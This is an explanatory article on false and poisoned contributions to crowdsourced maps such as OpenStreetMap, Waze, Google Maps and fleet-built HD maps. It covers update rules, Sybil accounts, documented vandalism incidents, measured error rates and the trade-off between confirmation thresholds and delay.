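# Poisoning and data quality in shared maps and models learned from crowdsourced contributions

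## How does a shared map learn from contributors it cannot check?

A shared map is a single stored or learned description of the world that many people or machines read and update. One example is OpenStreetMap, a free map database that volunteers have built since 2004. Others are the traffic and incident maps in the navigation apps Waze and Google Maps, the lane-level road maps that car makers hope to keep current using cameras on ordinary cars, and the stored models of streets and rooms that augmented-reality apps use to fix virtual objects in place. A contribution is anything that can change such a map, such as an edit, a report, a location trace, an image or a sensor reading.

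Operators accept contributions from strangers because surveying the roads themselves is slow and expensive. *High Definition Map Mapping and Update* (Wijaya, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes how companies make high-definition (HD) maps, which show the lanes, signs and boundaries that automated driving relies on. Companies survey roads with vehicles that carry laser scanners and high-grade positioning, but these vehicles cost so much that each company has only a few, and roads change every day. Ordinary cars cover far more ground with worse sensors. OpenStreetMap has more than 11 million registered accounts, and their edits enter the database without prior review. Its servers check that an upload is well formed but cannot check whether the road exists.

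An honest error is a wrong contribution made without intent to mislead, as when a mapper accidentally drags a junction out of place or a camera mistakes a billboard for a road sign. Poisoning is deliberately contributing false data to make the shared map, or a model trained on it, wrong. Honest errors seem to be more common, at least in OpenStreetMap, where Mapbox's *Can we validate every change on OSM* (2018) put low-quality changesets (groups of edits that one contributor uploads together) at 2% and vandalism at 0.2%. Unlike a careless mapper, a poisoner can use Sybil identities, which are multiple accounts or simulated devices controlled by a single attacker.

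### One closed road, from report to route

Suppose a burst water main closes a street, and the first driver to reach the barrier reports the closure in Waze. This is an example of collection, though much collection happens without anyone deciding to report anything. Alvi (2026) explains in *How Do GPS Apps Like Google Maps Know When There's Police Ahead?* that navigation apps estimate traffic from data that drivers' phones send as they move. Waze's guide for volunteer map editors lists other sources of closures, including the editors themselves, partner organisations, Waze staff and automatic detection.

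Software must then match the report to a particular stretch of road and a direction of travel. Waze saves the phone's location when the driver taps the report icon. According to an older page by a regional Waze community, drivers could close only roads within about 100 metres of themselves, and only in the direction they were driving. That limits where a driver can place a false report, provided the phone's reported position is true. Matching is harder for a car that compares its camera's view with a stored map, because a mismatch can mean either that the street has changed or that the car has misjudged its position. Wijaya and colleagues cite a proposal to score this risk from 0 to 100, explicitly trading missed detections against false alarms.

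The operator next aggregates the report with whatever else it has about the street. According to Waze's *Report road closures*, a report changes the reporter's own route at once, but the closure appears on the map for everyone else only after more drivers have reported it. This is multi-observer confirmation, which means accepting a change only after several contributors have reported it. The older community page describes a looser rule for quiet streets, where a single report closed the street for 30 minutes and a second one extended the closure. Waze also treats drivers' reports as the least reliable source and always removes them when they conflict with a closure from another source.

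Waze then keeps checking closures against traffic. It suspends a closure when a significant number of vehicles enter the closed segment within a short time, and restores it when very few do. In the company's example, an editor schedules a closure from 7 pm to 10 pm. Cars are still passing at 7, so the closure doesn't take effect until 7:15. Waze suspends it when cars reappear at 8:30 and restores it after five minutes without traffic.

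This test works less well on a false closure than it first appears to. Once the closure is on the map, Waze routes users away from the street, along with the phones that could have shown it was open. The contrary evidence has to come from drivers who ignore the detour or live on the street. A busy road will have plenty of these drivers, but a quiet one may stay empty because the map shows it as closed, and the lack of traffic then counts as support for the closure.

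Maps vary widely in how quickly they publish changes. OpenStreetMap releases its changes in files for every minute, hour and day, which developers use to keep their own copies of the database up to date (OpenStreetMap Wiki, *Planet.osm/diffs*). Few maps update that often. Topf (2023), in *Minutely updated map*, writes that the main map on the project's website is updated continuously, while some others are updated daily and most are probably updated only every few weeks or months. Those slower maps may never show a two-day street closure. Slow updates can also prolong mistakes. If a company copies the database in the hour between a false edit and its repair, its customers see the false edit until the company copies the database again.

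Finally, other people use the map and respond to the reports on it. If a driver finds no barrier and taps "Not there", Waze displays the report for less time. Google Maps shows an incident to drivers on the same road and asks them whether it is still there. These responses become new contributions at the first stage, whether the original report was true or false.

### What a contribution changes

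The stages look different depending on what the contributors are updating.

OpenStreetMap is a database that contributors edit directly. It stores points, lines and groups of these, each with descriptive tags. A mapper who knows about the burst main edits the tags of that street, and the new value replaces the old one. OpenStreetMap does hardly any aggregation, so the latest edit stands even if a hundred mappers have previously recorded the street as open. Checking happens afterwards, when other people notice the change and undo it.

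Waze and Google Maps keep a live estimate in which evidence expires. A closure has an end time, traffic can suspend it sooner, and a report that nobody supports fades from the display. A false report therefore tends to disappear without anyone repairing it. One exception is a closure that an editor has marked "HOV" (for lanes reserved for cars with several occupants). Waze never suspends these closures automatically, so it tells editors to use the mark with extra caution.

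When a fleet of cars builds an HD map, software learns the map's entries from many observations. *Assessing the Impact of Fleet Size on Crowdsourced Mapping* (Badibanga Kalenda, Bonnifait and Mittet, 2026) describes such a system for traffic signs and tests it in simulation with fleets of 5 to 50 cars. Each car's camera detects a sign, tracks it from frame to frame and averages the positions. When a car reports something that differs from its map, the cloud server issues a "job request", which asks every car entering that area to upload what it detects. The server groups nearby detections from different cars into clusters, treats each cluster as one sign, and inserts, moves or deletes signs accordingly. The request stays open until the new map reaches a required quality, and only then do all vehicles receive it. A single report of a change therefore prompts the server to collect observations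 from other cars, and the map stays the same until those cars have passed.

The simulated cameras classified 95% of signs correctly, missed about 10% and had a false-positive rate of around 2%, which the authors consider typical. The simulation included only honest errors, so the results don't show how the clustering would cope with a car that deliberately sent false reports.

One car's view can also mislead even when its camera works properly. Wijaya and colleagues point out that a vehicle parked in front of a sign can look much like the sign's removal to a single passing car. Comparing passes made at different times helps. One method in their review improved the F1 score by 14.46% over single-pass detection. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real changes that the method finds.

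Wijaya and colleagues discuss newer systems, such as HDMapNet and MapTR, that use a neural network to turn camera images directly into lane lines and boundaries. If contributed images also train such a network, a false contribution can affect the map far from the place it depicts, because the same network draws every street. An editor then has no single entry to revert.

### The update rule

Underneath most of these schemes is a piece of elementary probability. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 2/3 gives odds of 2 to 1. Write C for "the street is closed" and r for a report that says so. Then, as Orloff and Bloom (2014), in *Bayesian Updating*, derive it,

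O(C | r) = O(C) × P(r | C) / P(r | not C)

In words, the posterior odds (after the report) equal the prior odds (before it) times the likelihood ratio of the report. The ratio compares how probable such a report is if the street is closed with how probable it is if the street is open. A ratio above 1 raises the odds of a closure. A car that drives straight through is also a contribution, with a ratio well below 1. For n reports the ratios multiply:

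O(C | r₁, …, rₙ) = O(C) × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

The prior odds of a change depend on what has reportedly changed. Wijaya and colleagues reproduce a standard division of HD maps that puts fallen trees in a layer that changes within minutes, roadworks and lane closures in one that changes within hours, and lanes and traffic signals in one that changes over days or longer. A report that a lane is closed today therefore starts from better odds than a report that the junction has moved, and needs less support.

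Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and robots have built maps this way for decades. An occupancy grid divides the surroundings into small cells and stores the log-odds that each one is occupied. Each sensor reading adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, as *OHM* (2022) describes. A laser return from inside the cell raises the total, and a beam that passes through lowers it. A rule like "show the closure after several reports" is the same sum with an equal weight for every report and a fixed threshold.

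*Equivalence and Divergence of Bayesian Log-Odds and Dempster's Combination Rule* (Berlenko and Krinkin, 2026) describes two practical details of these grids that matter for poisoning. First, implementations commonly cap the log-odds at plus or minus 10, which corresponds to probabilities of about 0.99995 and 0.00005. The cap limits how far an attacker can push a cell, but it also limits the protection that a long honest history gives, because contrary evidence worth 10 units brings a capped cell back to even odds whether fifty or five thousand earlier observations supported it. The cap also makes the result depend on the order of the readings, unlike a plain sum, and gives recent readings more weight. Second, the log-odds alone cannot distinguish a cell nobody has observed from one where the evidence is evenly split, so some grids also keep a count of observations. The distinction would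 matter for our street too, since a closure that ten people assert and ten deny deserves a closer look than one that nobody has mentioned.

The rule is correct given its assumptions, and the assumptions are mostly about the contributors.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the reports are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether the street is closed, one report doesn't change the probability of another. Correlated error, in which one cause makes several observers wrong, violates this condition. The fleet simulation by Badibanga Kalenda and colleagues leaves it out. They give each sensor a constant offset, for faults such as a badly mounted camera, plus fresh noise for each detection, but they draw each sensor's offset separately, so a larger fleet averages the offsets away. If a whole production run of cars had the same badly mounted camera, adding more of those cars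 would only make the wrong position look more certain.

The operator also has to know the likelihood ratios, which means knowing how often contributors report closures on open streets. The operator can estimate that rate for honest drivers from past reports, but a poisoner who has decided to report a street as closed will do so whether it is closed or open. The true likelihood ratio of the poisoner's report is therefore 1, and the report should not change the odds. It does harm when the operator applies the honest driver's ratio to it. An attacker who controls k Sybil accounts does more harm, because the operator then multiplies the odds by k of these ratios when it should multiply by none.

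The street also has to stay the same while the reports come in. If the crew fixes the main at noon, the morning's reports become misleading, even though they were all true when made. Live maps handle this by letting reports expire, so they need a steady supply of new ones.

### What the attacker can do

A threat model lists what the defender assumes an attacker can do. Without one, the claim that a map "resists poisoning" has no definite meaning. Four things matter most for shared maps.

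The number of accounts one person controls is the first consideration, because most limits apply to each account separately. Waze advises drivers to report at most about once a minute. If it flags an account for excessive reporting, it blocks that account for 24 hours, then 7 days, then 30 days. These limits constrain someone with several hundred accounts much less than someone with one.

Attacks also differ in whether they fake the data or alter the scene. A faked contribution describes something that no sensor saw, and proof that the contributor was really in the street would stop it. That proof doesn't help when the attacker puts an unauthorised barrier across the street, because the drivers who report it are real, separate people telling the truth about what they saw. They pass every check on contributors, but their errors are correlated because they all saw the same barrier, and the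 map is still wrong about whether the road is legally open.

Attackers also differ in how much they know about the system. One who knows how many reports a closure needs can supply exactly that many and attract little notice, whereas one who has to guess will waste effort or overshoot. Operators publish some of this information. Waze explains how it ranks sources and how suspension works, but says only that a "significant number" of vehicles triggers a suspension.

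The effort an attack takes depends on its aim. To falsify one street for one evening, an attacker only has to outweigh the few people who happen to pass, and on a minor road there may be none. Damaging a map broadly takes many false contributions, and rate limits and human reviewers are best placed to catch attacks of that size. A learned map complicates this because an attacker may be able to target a single kind of object, such as one type of sign, through contributions spread over many places.

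### Four measures for a defence

Later comparisons need common yardsticks. Four will do:

- false changes accepted: the share of false contributions that reach other users of the map;
- true changes rejected: the share of real changes that contributors report but the map never shows;
- delay: the time from a change in the world to its appearance on the map;
- survival: the time from the appearance of a false change to its disappearance from the copies that people use.

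Badibanga Kalenda and colleagues use a single score that combines position errors with penalties for signs the map wrongly includes or omits. This makes fleets easy to compare, but a missing stop sign and an invented one have different consequences for the driver, and the score does not account for time.

At one extreme, OpenStreetMap accepts practically every well-formed edit. It therefore rejects almost no true changes, and edits reach its own database with almost no delay. But it also accepts almost all false changes, and its defence consists almost entirely of correcting them quickly. Waze requires further reports of a closure, so fewer false closures reach other drivers. However, a real closure isn't shown until a second driver reports it, which on a quiet street may happen after the road has reopened. An operator would therefore want a higher threshold for busy roads than for quiet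 streets, because the number of reports that arrives within a minute on a busy road may be more than a quiet street produces in a day.

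## How do false contributions get in, and how common are they?

An operator needs to know how often false reports arrive, both to set a threshold like that and to use the update rule. Well-known incidents show how false contributions get through and what harm they do, but they don't reveal how often this happens, because they include only cases that somebody noticed and thought worth telling.

### Documented incidents

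Around the start of April 2026, someone changed the name of Othman Faraj School in Kirkuk, in northern Iraq, to "Iranian Consulate" on Google Maps. According to Shafaq News' *When maps lie* (2026), parents began receiving alarming messages about the label that morning. Some rushed to collect their children, and others kept calling the school, whose staff were also distressed. Locals also described a student who relabelled his own school "American Military Base" as a prank, which caused similar anxiety.

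Nobody has publicly named whoever renamed the first school. Education officials referred the case to the police and the national intelligence service, but no one has announced an arrest. Google confirmed that it had removed the labels but didn't say when or why, so we don't know how long they were up. Saif Ra'ad, a security analyst, told Shafaq News that the labels were useless for choosing targets because armed forces work from verified intelligence, but they still caused panic among parents. The education directorate then told every head teacher in the province to keep checking their school's name on online maps, which leaves detection to people who have no control over the map.

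About two weeks after the Kirkuk relabelling, Google announced that its Gemini model would screen proposed place names for social and political commentary before publication, according to Android Authority's *Google Maps taps Gemini to crack down on political vandalism* (2026). "Iranian Consulate" might not count as commentary, since it is an ordinary name on the wrong building.

Contributors can also put false information in a photo without changing the listing's own details. *Google Maps Phone Number in Photo Scam* (Search Engine Roundtable, September 2026) describes a case reported by Naomi Stevens, a search-marketing specialist whose client was a roofing company. A Google Maps contributor had added an AI-generated picture to the company's profile, with the right company name but someone else's phone number. Google displayed it so prominently that it looked like the profile's cover image.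 The same contributor had uploaded more than 150 photos to unrelated businesses across the United States. Stevens found the same phone number on other businesses' images, though she doesn't say she checked all 150.

GSMinfo, a Ukrainian technology site, points out that the official phone field on a listing can stay correct throughout such a scam. Checking that field for changes would therefore find nothing. Stevens reported the image and contacted support, which sent her a list of solutions to other problems. She also uploaded more pictures to push the fake one down, but that didn't work. Google removed the account and its images after the story appeared on 10 September, and Search Engine Roundtable noted the removal in an update the next day. It is unclear how long the pictures had been up or how many customers rang the wrong number. GSMinfo adds that there is no evidence of premium charges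 for the calls.

Google had already written in an earlier blog post that scammers were overlaying false phone numbers on contributed photos, and that it had deployed a machine-learning model to recognise them. Such a model may respond differently to a number that is part of a generated picture than to one pasted over a photograph. SlashGear's *Looking For A Business On Google Maps?* (2026) also cites a May 2026 complaint on Google's help forum about several accounts that seemed to be running similar scams, so the account that Google removed may have been one of many.

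Removal has only a limited effect when the attacker can upload again. The Brussels Times' *Google pulls illegal drug ads from Maps following Brussels investigation* reports that journalists at the Brussels outlet Bruzz found drug dealers advertising through invented shops on Google Maps. The dealers also added AI-generated pictures to the profiles of real shops that sold CBD, a legal cannabis product. One shopkeeper told Bruzz that getting a picture removed could take up to two days and that new ones appeared almost at once. If so, the profile showed an advert nearly all the time despite the removals. Google took the listings down after Bruzz's investigation.

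The Berlin artist Simon Weckert made Google Maps show a traffic jam without using fake data, by pulling a handcart containing 99 phones through the city. In Android Authority's *One year, 99 phones* (2020), he explains that he spent more than a year getting the phones together. Friends lent him theirs, with Google accounts and SIM cards, and he rented the rest for the day. The jam on the map was temporary, and the public learned of it from his own video, which spread widely in February 2020. He has kept the date of the performance secret in case Google acts against the accounts.

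Weckert's phones were all in the street and moving at walking pace. The mistake was to infer from slow phones that cars were slow. He got the idea at a May Day demonstration, where the app showed a huge jam in an area with a dense crowd on foot and hardly any cars. The same error has therefore happened both by accident and on purpose, and the location traces would look much alike. His 99 accounts worked as Sybil identities for the day, even though the borrowed ones had real owners. Others have since repeated the trick with as few as 20 phones, and researchers have used simulated vehicles against Waze, which requires no phones at all.

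The harm from Weckert's cart is hard to judge. According to the Japan Media Arts Festival's award page for *Google Maps Hacks*, he intended to turn a green street red on the map so that navigation apps would send cars another way. Neither account gives the number of drivers who took the detour. Google told journalists that it loved seeing creative uses of its maps, "whether via car or cart or camel".

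Some players of Pokémon GO, an augmented-reality game in which people walk around outdoors to find virtual creatures, added nonexistent parks and lakes to OpenStreetMap. The game draws on OpenStreetMap data, and these players hoped the additions would make creatures easier to find close to home. Everyone else who used the data got the invented parks and lakes too. Juhász, Novack and colleagues (2020), in *Cartographic Vandalism in the Era of Location-Based Games*, traced 2,058 harmful changesets to 815 of these players between June 2016 and December 2019. The edits created 5,277 map elements and modified another 5,266, or about five per changeset in total.

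That averages two or three changesets per player, and Juhász and colleagues describe the vandalism as short-lived and sporadic. A much smaller and more persistent group of 174 users made the repairs, in 1,410 changesets. Volunteers found and fixed most of the damage within a day, and got faster over the years.

In New York, quickly correcting a false name in the source map did not keep it out of other services. On 10 August 2018, an OpenStreetMap user gave the city an antisemitic name and renamed several landmarks after neo-Nazi memes. Volunteers corrected the city's name within two hours and blocked the user, according to OpenStreetMap's *OSM condemns recent anti-semitic vandalism* (2018). Twenty days later, at around 5 a.m. New York time, the name appeared in Snapchat, Citi Bike and Zillow, VentureBeat reported. TIME found that OpenStreetMap's own site did not show the name that morning.

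All these apps got their maps from Mapbox, which had taken in the edit with other OpenStreetMap data. According to The Map Room's *Anti-Semitic Map Vandalism Strikes Mapbox* (2018), Mapbox's review system flagged the change on 16 August, a human editor approved it by mistake, and it reached the public map two weeks later. Mapbox's Eric Gundersen explains in *Zero tolerance for hate speech* that the software marked the change as significant because it affected a major label, but did not treat the wording as an extra risk because "Jew" occurs in many valid place names. Mapbox had blocked all of that user's other edits. The name was live for four hours, and longer on phones that had stored the map. Mapbox removed it 57 minutes after a customer reported it.

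If The Map Room's dates are right, OpenStreetMap had undone the edit six days before Mapbox flagged it. A reviewer who could see that reversal could have rejected the label with little thought. Mapbox's pipeline had carried the false edit forward without the correction. A member of OpenStreetMap's data working group, which deals with vandalism, told TechSpot (2018) that companies using an old copy of the data might still display the wrong name. Gundersen blamed the failure on a design that let one person release a flagged edit, and promised redundant reviews.

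Vandalism can lead an operator to suspend public editing. In 2015 a series of juvenile edits got past the moderators of Google's Map Maker, which let the public edit Google's maps. According to The Map Room, Google apologised, suspended the program temporarily and closed it for good in 2017. During the suspension, honest contributors could not use it to correct the map either.

### Measured rates

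The rate of false contributions depends on which contributions are counted in the denominator. *Detecting vandalism in OpenStreetMap* (Neis, 2017) shows how much this choice matters. Pascal Neis, a researcher who builds monitoring tools for OpenStreetMap, inspected changesets by hand from 5 January to 12 February 2017, a period he calls four weeks although it is five and a half. By his estimate he looked at 1,200 changesets, give or take 200. He commented on 283 of them to ask the contributors what they were doing, and judged 45% of the 283, or about 127, to be related to vandalism. Those 127 are roughly 9% to 13% of all the changesets he inspected.

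But Neis searched specifically for suspicious changes, using his own tool to list them, and concentrated on new contributors who mostly deleted things, on made-up features and on Pokémon edits. Even within that selection, 127 is only about 9% to 13% of the changesets he inspected. His 45% is the share of vandalism among the edits that one experienced mapper thought worth querying after setting aside the ordinary ones. It is more than 200 times the 0.2% that Mapbox reported a year later, but the two figures are compatible because Mapbox's covers all changesets.

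The replies show how hard it is to tell poisoning from honest error by looking at an edit. Neis received 70 replies, only 20 of them from the person who had made the changeset. Contributors often thanked him or said they hadn't known their changes would go into the live database. In South Africa, newcomers to humanitarian mapping projects had been deleting buildings and redrawing them almost unchanged. That destroys the record of earlier edits and looks like a mass deletion, but Neis attributed it to poor instructions.

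Mapbox started from a broader stream of edits. Its 2018 presentation breaks the problems down by kind:

| Kind of problem | Per million changes |
|---|---|
| Incorrect labels | 570 |
| Editing failures, such as dragged points | 300 |
| Spam | 160 |
| Harmful deletions | 100 |
| Obscene labels | 50 |
| Graffiti | 20 |

The last four rows, which are the most likely to be deliberate, add up to 330 per million, or 0.033%. That is much lower than the 0.2% that Mapbox classed as vandalism, probably partly because Mapbox's figure is a share of changesets. Mapbox counted about 30,000 changesets and 2 million altered features a day, an average of 67 features per changeset, and a single obscene label is enough to make the whole changeset count as vandalism. The boundary between honest and deliberate errors is also rough, because somebody may have entered an incorrect label on purpose and some harmful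 deletions were surely accidents.

According to Gundersen's post, Mapbox was reviewing about 70,000 map changes a day and blocking around 50 incidents of vandalism from OpenStreetMap, which gives a third figure of about 0.07%. The daily count is close to the presentation's, since 0.2% of 30,000 changesets is 60. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the figures were independent, because both come from the same company and probably from much the same review process. Both would omit anything that process couldn't recognise.

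Honest mistakes seem to be more common than vandalism. According to Mapbox, about 20,000 new contributors joined OpenStreetMap each month, and 30% of them made a mistake in their first ten edits. That's 6,000 people a month, compared with perhaps 1,800 vandalised changesets, so many flagged edits are likely to be innocent. A commenter called SomeoneElse made this point under *Validation talk at SOTM Milan* (manoharuss, 2018), a post about the same presentation. He was discussing edits that users had reported to the data working group as vandalism, and he thought that at most three of the last six reports were correct. New users still learning to edit were a more common explanation.

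These are also averages over ordinary periods, so they are a poor guide to bursts such as the mass vandalism of OpenStreetMap in Israel in 2023.

Google's published totals are far larger, but they can't be converted to rates without the number of edits submitted. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Maps Blocked 292 Million Reviews & Removed 13 Million Fake Profiles* (2026) reports that, by Google's count, the company blocked 79 million "inaccurate or unverified" edits and restricted 783,000 accounts in 2025. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Maps Blocked 240 Million Fake Reviews, 70 Million Edits* reports that in 2024 Google blocked or removed more than 70 million edits that violated its policies and restricted more than 900,000 accounts. The higher edit total in 2025 might reflect more abuse, better detection or a different definition, since the wording changed between the two years. Blocking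 unverified edits may also reject some true changes.

Google reported in a post that it took down more than 3 million fake business profiles in 2018, over 90% of them before any user could see them. Users could therefore have seen up to about 300,000, and they reported more than 250,000. The 90% is a share of the profiles Google removed, so it does not account for fake profiles that Google never found.

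### Live traffic reports

False incident reports on Waze are harder to check than false map features, because a stopped car on the hard shoulder is gone within the hour, while a mapper can still look for a suspicious lake a week after someone has added it. To count the false reports, a researcher has to match each report with an independent record, such as a police log or roadside video, and decide how close in time and distance a match must be. If 60 of 100 reports match the police log, the other 40 may be false, or they may describe minor incidents that nobody logged. Based on the log alone, the false share could be anywhere between 0% and 40%. Continuous video of the road would narrow this range. The researcher also has to decide how to treat duplicates, because five drivers reporting one crash can count as five confirmed reports or as one confirmed incident.

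Stories about deliberate false reports on Waze don't give the total number of reports, so they can't show how common false ones are. *To Save Mobile Crowdsourcing from Cheap-talk* (Hao and Duan, 2023) cites two such stories to motivate a mathematical model. In one, residents of suburban streets reported nonexistent crashes and speed traps to divert rush-hour traffic. In the other, some police officers reported that a road was free of congestion to attract drivers whom they could catch speeding.

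These stories don't show how common false contributions are, but the motives matter for defence. Hao and Duan point out that such contributors differ from attackers who simply want the platform to be wrong. A resident who wants the street to look blocked will be reporting the truth when a lorry really does block it, so an operator checking that resident's record may find a fair number of accurate reports.

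Their model also covers the case where every user has a motive of this kind. Each user sees whether a service is good or bad, and each wants the platform's rating to be as high, or as low, as possible. If the platform follows the majority, users report whatever suits them, regardless of what they saw. The platform then does worse than if it had ignored the reports and used its prior estimate. Because these reports don't depend on the service's quality, their true likelihood ratio is 1, like that of a poisoner's reports. This is an extreme case, since many drivers on real streets don't care either way, but a quiet street where only the residents report might come close.

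There is better evidence on how fast true reports appear. In a study published in the *Journal of Experimental Criminology*, researchers at the University of the Sunshine Coast in Australia examined Waze's police alerts at 33 roadside sites in South East Queensland. Digital Trends reports that alerts appeared within 14 minutes of an officer taking up position to measure speeds. Where the limit was around 100 km/h, the share of drivers speeding fell from 62% to 12% once an alert was on the map.

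The officers really were there, so the study gives no rate of false alerts. It does give a figure for delay, one of the four measures set out earlier, and suggests how strongly drivers respond to the app's alerts. Drivers cannot tell a false alert from a true one until they have passed the reported spot, so a false alert would presumably slow traffic in much the same way. It might take longer to disappear than a true alert takes to appear, because drivers who see a police car have a reason to warn others, while those who pass an empty verge may not bother to report that nobody is there.

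### How long false entries stay

The rate at which false contributions arrive is only half of what a user of the map needs to know. Over a long enough period,

average number of false entries on the map = arrivals per day × average days each one stays

This is Little's law from queueing theory. It holds however individual stays are distributed, but it requires the mean stay, which for map vandalism is very different from the median.

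*Exploring the Effects of Pokémon Go Vandalism on OpenStreetMap*, a 2019 talk by Juhász, Hochmair and colleagues, put the median time to repair Pokémon vandalism at 8.5 hours. The mean was about 19 days, and the longest case lasted about two years. Their article the following year covered 2,058 harmful changesets over some 1,280 days, or about 1.6 a day. If each had lasted 8.5 hours, an average of about half a harmful changeset would have been on the map at any moment. Using the 19-day mean gives about 30. These estimates are rough because they combine two versions of the data, but the gap between them is too wide for that to matter much.

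Nearly all of those 30 changesets come from the minority that took a long time to fix. The half of the edits that volunteers fixed within 8.5 hours contribute less than a third of one changeset to the total. The community can therefore repair a typical bad edit the same day, even though a typical bad edit that someone comes across has been there for weeks. The bad edits that a company picks up by copying the database every month will mostly be these long-lasting ones.

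A map can fill with errors even if nobody contributes anything false, because reports can stay on it too long. In October 2026, Google Maps users noticed crash and police reports that would not go away. A report normally expires if other users don't confirm it, but during the fault reports stayed active for hours or days (McNeal, 2026, *Google Maps is flooded with incident reports that won't go away*). One user complained about alerts from 10 hours before, and another complaint was already a week old. The problem appeared to affect all platforms, including phones and the web. Users reported it in Chicago, among other areas, and McNeal noticed numerous incidents around Indianapolis, Minneapolis and Iowa City. He suspected a fault on Google's servers, but the cause was unknown when he wrote.

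Each of those reports may have been true when a driver made it. If an incident usually stays on the map for one hour and a fault keeps it there for ten, the map will show ten times as many incidents from the same rate of honest reports, by Little's law, and most of the crashes among them will have been cleared. Drivers then detour around clear roads or learn to ignore the symbols, including the ones that are still true.

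A fake crash report from Chicago that week would have stayed active for the same extra time as the honest ones, without its author needing more accounts.

### What no count includes

All these counts depend on somebody noticing a bad edit. For the Pokémon study, Juhász and colleagues started from repairs and traced them back to the edits they corrected. This is a sensible way to collect a large sample, but it misses any invented pond that nobody repaired. An edit that is still on the map also has no repair time to include in the average. Both the number of harmful edits and their mean survival are therefore likely to be too low. In the abstract of their 2019 talk, *Exploring the Effects of Pokémon Go Vandalism on OpenStreetMap*, the researchers accept that the community can't be expected to find every harmful edit.

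The famous cases are also skewed toward errors that people were likely to find out about. An offensive name on a major city will not last long on a public map, and neither will a school labelled as a consulate. Weckert published a video of his own attack. Someone who wanted an error to last would choose something less conspicuous, in a place with few mappers, and might add evidence to support it. TechSpot mentions a vandal who in 2010 invented a town called West Harrisburg and traced GPS routes for its non-existent streets across farms and forests. A single private road marked as public would attract much less attention than an invented town.

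Ecologists who can't count every fish in a lake have a way of estimating the ones they missed. They catch and mark some, release them, make a second catch and see how many of those have marks. With n₁ in the first catch, n₂ in the second and m in both, the estimated total is

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Two teams looking for bad edits could do the same. Mapbox's presentation nearly gives the overlap, since it reports that OpenStreetMap fixes 50% of issues. If this means that OpenStreetMap volunteers fix half of the problems Mapbox finds, and the two groups search independently, then the volunteers catch about half of all problems.

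The second "if" isn't plausible for map edits. It assumes that finding an error in one search makes it no more likely to turn up in the other, but both groups are likely to notice an obscene label and miss a lake with slightly wrong edges. The searches therefore overlap more than they would by chance, and the estimated total comes out too low. This is the problem of correlated error again, now among the checkers. For poisoning the bias could be severe, because a careful attacker chooses the kind of change that both groups overlook.

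The remaining option is to plant false contributions and count how many get caught. Doing this on a live map would be vandalism, and a private copy lacks the volunteers who catch most false contributions. Researchers using simulated or recorded data can at least set the number of false contributions in advance and measure the share that a particular defence misses.

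## How many independent observers does a change need?

Waiting for several reports before updating a map keeps out some false changes but delays true ones, and simple probability gives the size of both effects. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of the places on a map have changed since the last survey. A car that passes a changed place detects the change 80% of the time, and a car that passes an unchanged place wrongly reports a change 5% of the time.

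If one car passes each of 10,000 such places, the operator receives 80 reports from the 100 places that have changed and 495 from the 9,900 that haven't. Of these 575 reports, 80 are true, so a single report has about a 14% chance of being right.

Further reports help quickly. Each one multiplies the odds of a change by its likelihood ratio, which is 0.80 / 0.05 = 16. Starting from prior odds of 1 to 99, n independent reports give

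O(change | n reports) = (1/99) × 16ⁿ

Two reports bring the probability to 72% and three bring it to 98%. Rarer changes don't need many more reports, because each extra report makes up for a change being sixteen times rarer. If only one place in 1,000 has changed, three reports give 80% and a fourth gives more than 98%. These figures all assume that the reports are independent.

### When observers are wrong together

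Now add a 1% chance that an unchanged road has some feature that fools every observer. The probability of getting n reports from an unchanged road becomes

P(n reports | no change) = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05ⁿ

The probability of three false reports is about 0.0101, compared with 0.000125 from independent errors alone. This makes them 81 times as likely and lowers the probability of a real change after three reports from 98% to 34%.

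Asking for more reports does not fix this. Two reports also give a 34% chance that the change is real, four give 29% and ten give about 10%. Agreement is suspicious when it is higher than the detectors' miss rate would predict. Cars miss one real change in five, so ten cars passing a real change would all report it only 11% of the time, whereas the shared cause makes all ten report a change every time.

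That decline depends on the shared cause fooling every car. If it fooled each car only 80% of the time, the same rate at which cars detect a real change, the probability would level off near 50% as more cars reported. For the probability to reach 98%, the shared cause would have to affect fewer than about one unchanged place in 5,000.

Identical detectors tend to make correlated errors. Cars of one model carry the same camera and run the same software, so if one misidentifies a billboard as a speed-limit sign, the rest probably will too. Badibanga Kalenda and colleagues name poles and billboards as causes of false detections, but their simulation scatters the false detections at random across each camera's view. A real billboard stays in one place, so detections of it from many cars would form a tight cluster, which is what their server accepts as a sign.

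The scene itself can also cause every observer to make the same error. A branch that has grown over a sign hides it from cars of every make until somebody cuts the branch back. An attacker who alters the road, for instance by putting up a false sign, creates the same kind of error on purpose.

Copying is harder for an operator to notice, because the contributors really are separate. Several navigation services may pass on the same faulty roadworks feed. Ten OpenStreetMap volunteers may trace a road from the same aerial photograph. If the photograph is five metres out of place, all ten versions will be too, so the operator should treat them as one piece of evidence about the road's position.

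For positions, which mapping software usually averages, a standard formula gives the loss. If every pair of readings has correlation ρ, the average of n readings is as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, thirty cars are worth 4.4 independent cars, and no fleet of any size is worth more than five.

An operator can do better by choosing observers who are unlikely to share a fault. Suppose the 1% shared cause is a flaw in one manufacturer's detector, and other manufacturers' detectors have flaws that cause errors in different places. Three reports from three different makes of car then give a 96% probability of a real change, compared with 34% for three cars of the same make. Using several makes doesn't help with the overgrown branch or the false sign, so for those the operator needs a different kind of evidence, such as the road authority's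 records.

### What waiting costs

On a quiet road, confirming a change can take most of a day. If one contributing car passes every two hours on average and detects the change 80% of the time, three reports take an average of 3 / 0.8 = 3.75 passes, or 7.5 hours. If the cars arrive at random, about one change in seven takes more than 12 hours to be reported three times.

Many changes don't last that long. The table's last column gives the share of four-hour closures that would receive enough reports before the road reopened.

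| Reports required | Probability of a real change | With a 1% shared cause | Average wait | Four-hour closures shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 12% | 2.5 hours | 80% |
| 2 | 72% | 34% | 5 hours | 48% |
| 3 | 98% | 34% | 7.5 hours | 22% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 29% | 10 hours | 8% |

A three-report rule would therefore miss 78% of these closures, even though every report was true. If the reports share a cause, waiting for the third also adds 2.5 hours of delay without increasing confidence.

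On a main road where a contributing car passes every 30 seconds, three reports arrive in less than two minutes on average. The operator can require many more reports there without waiting long.

### Thresholds for different roads and errors

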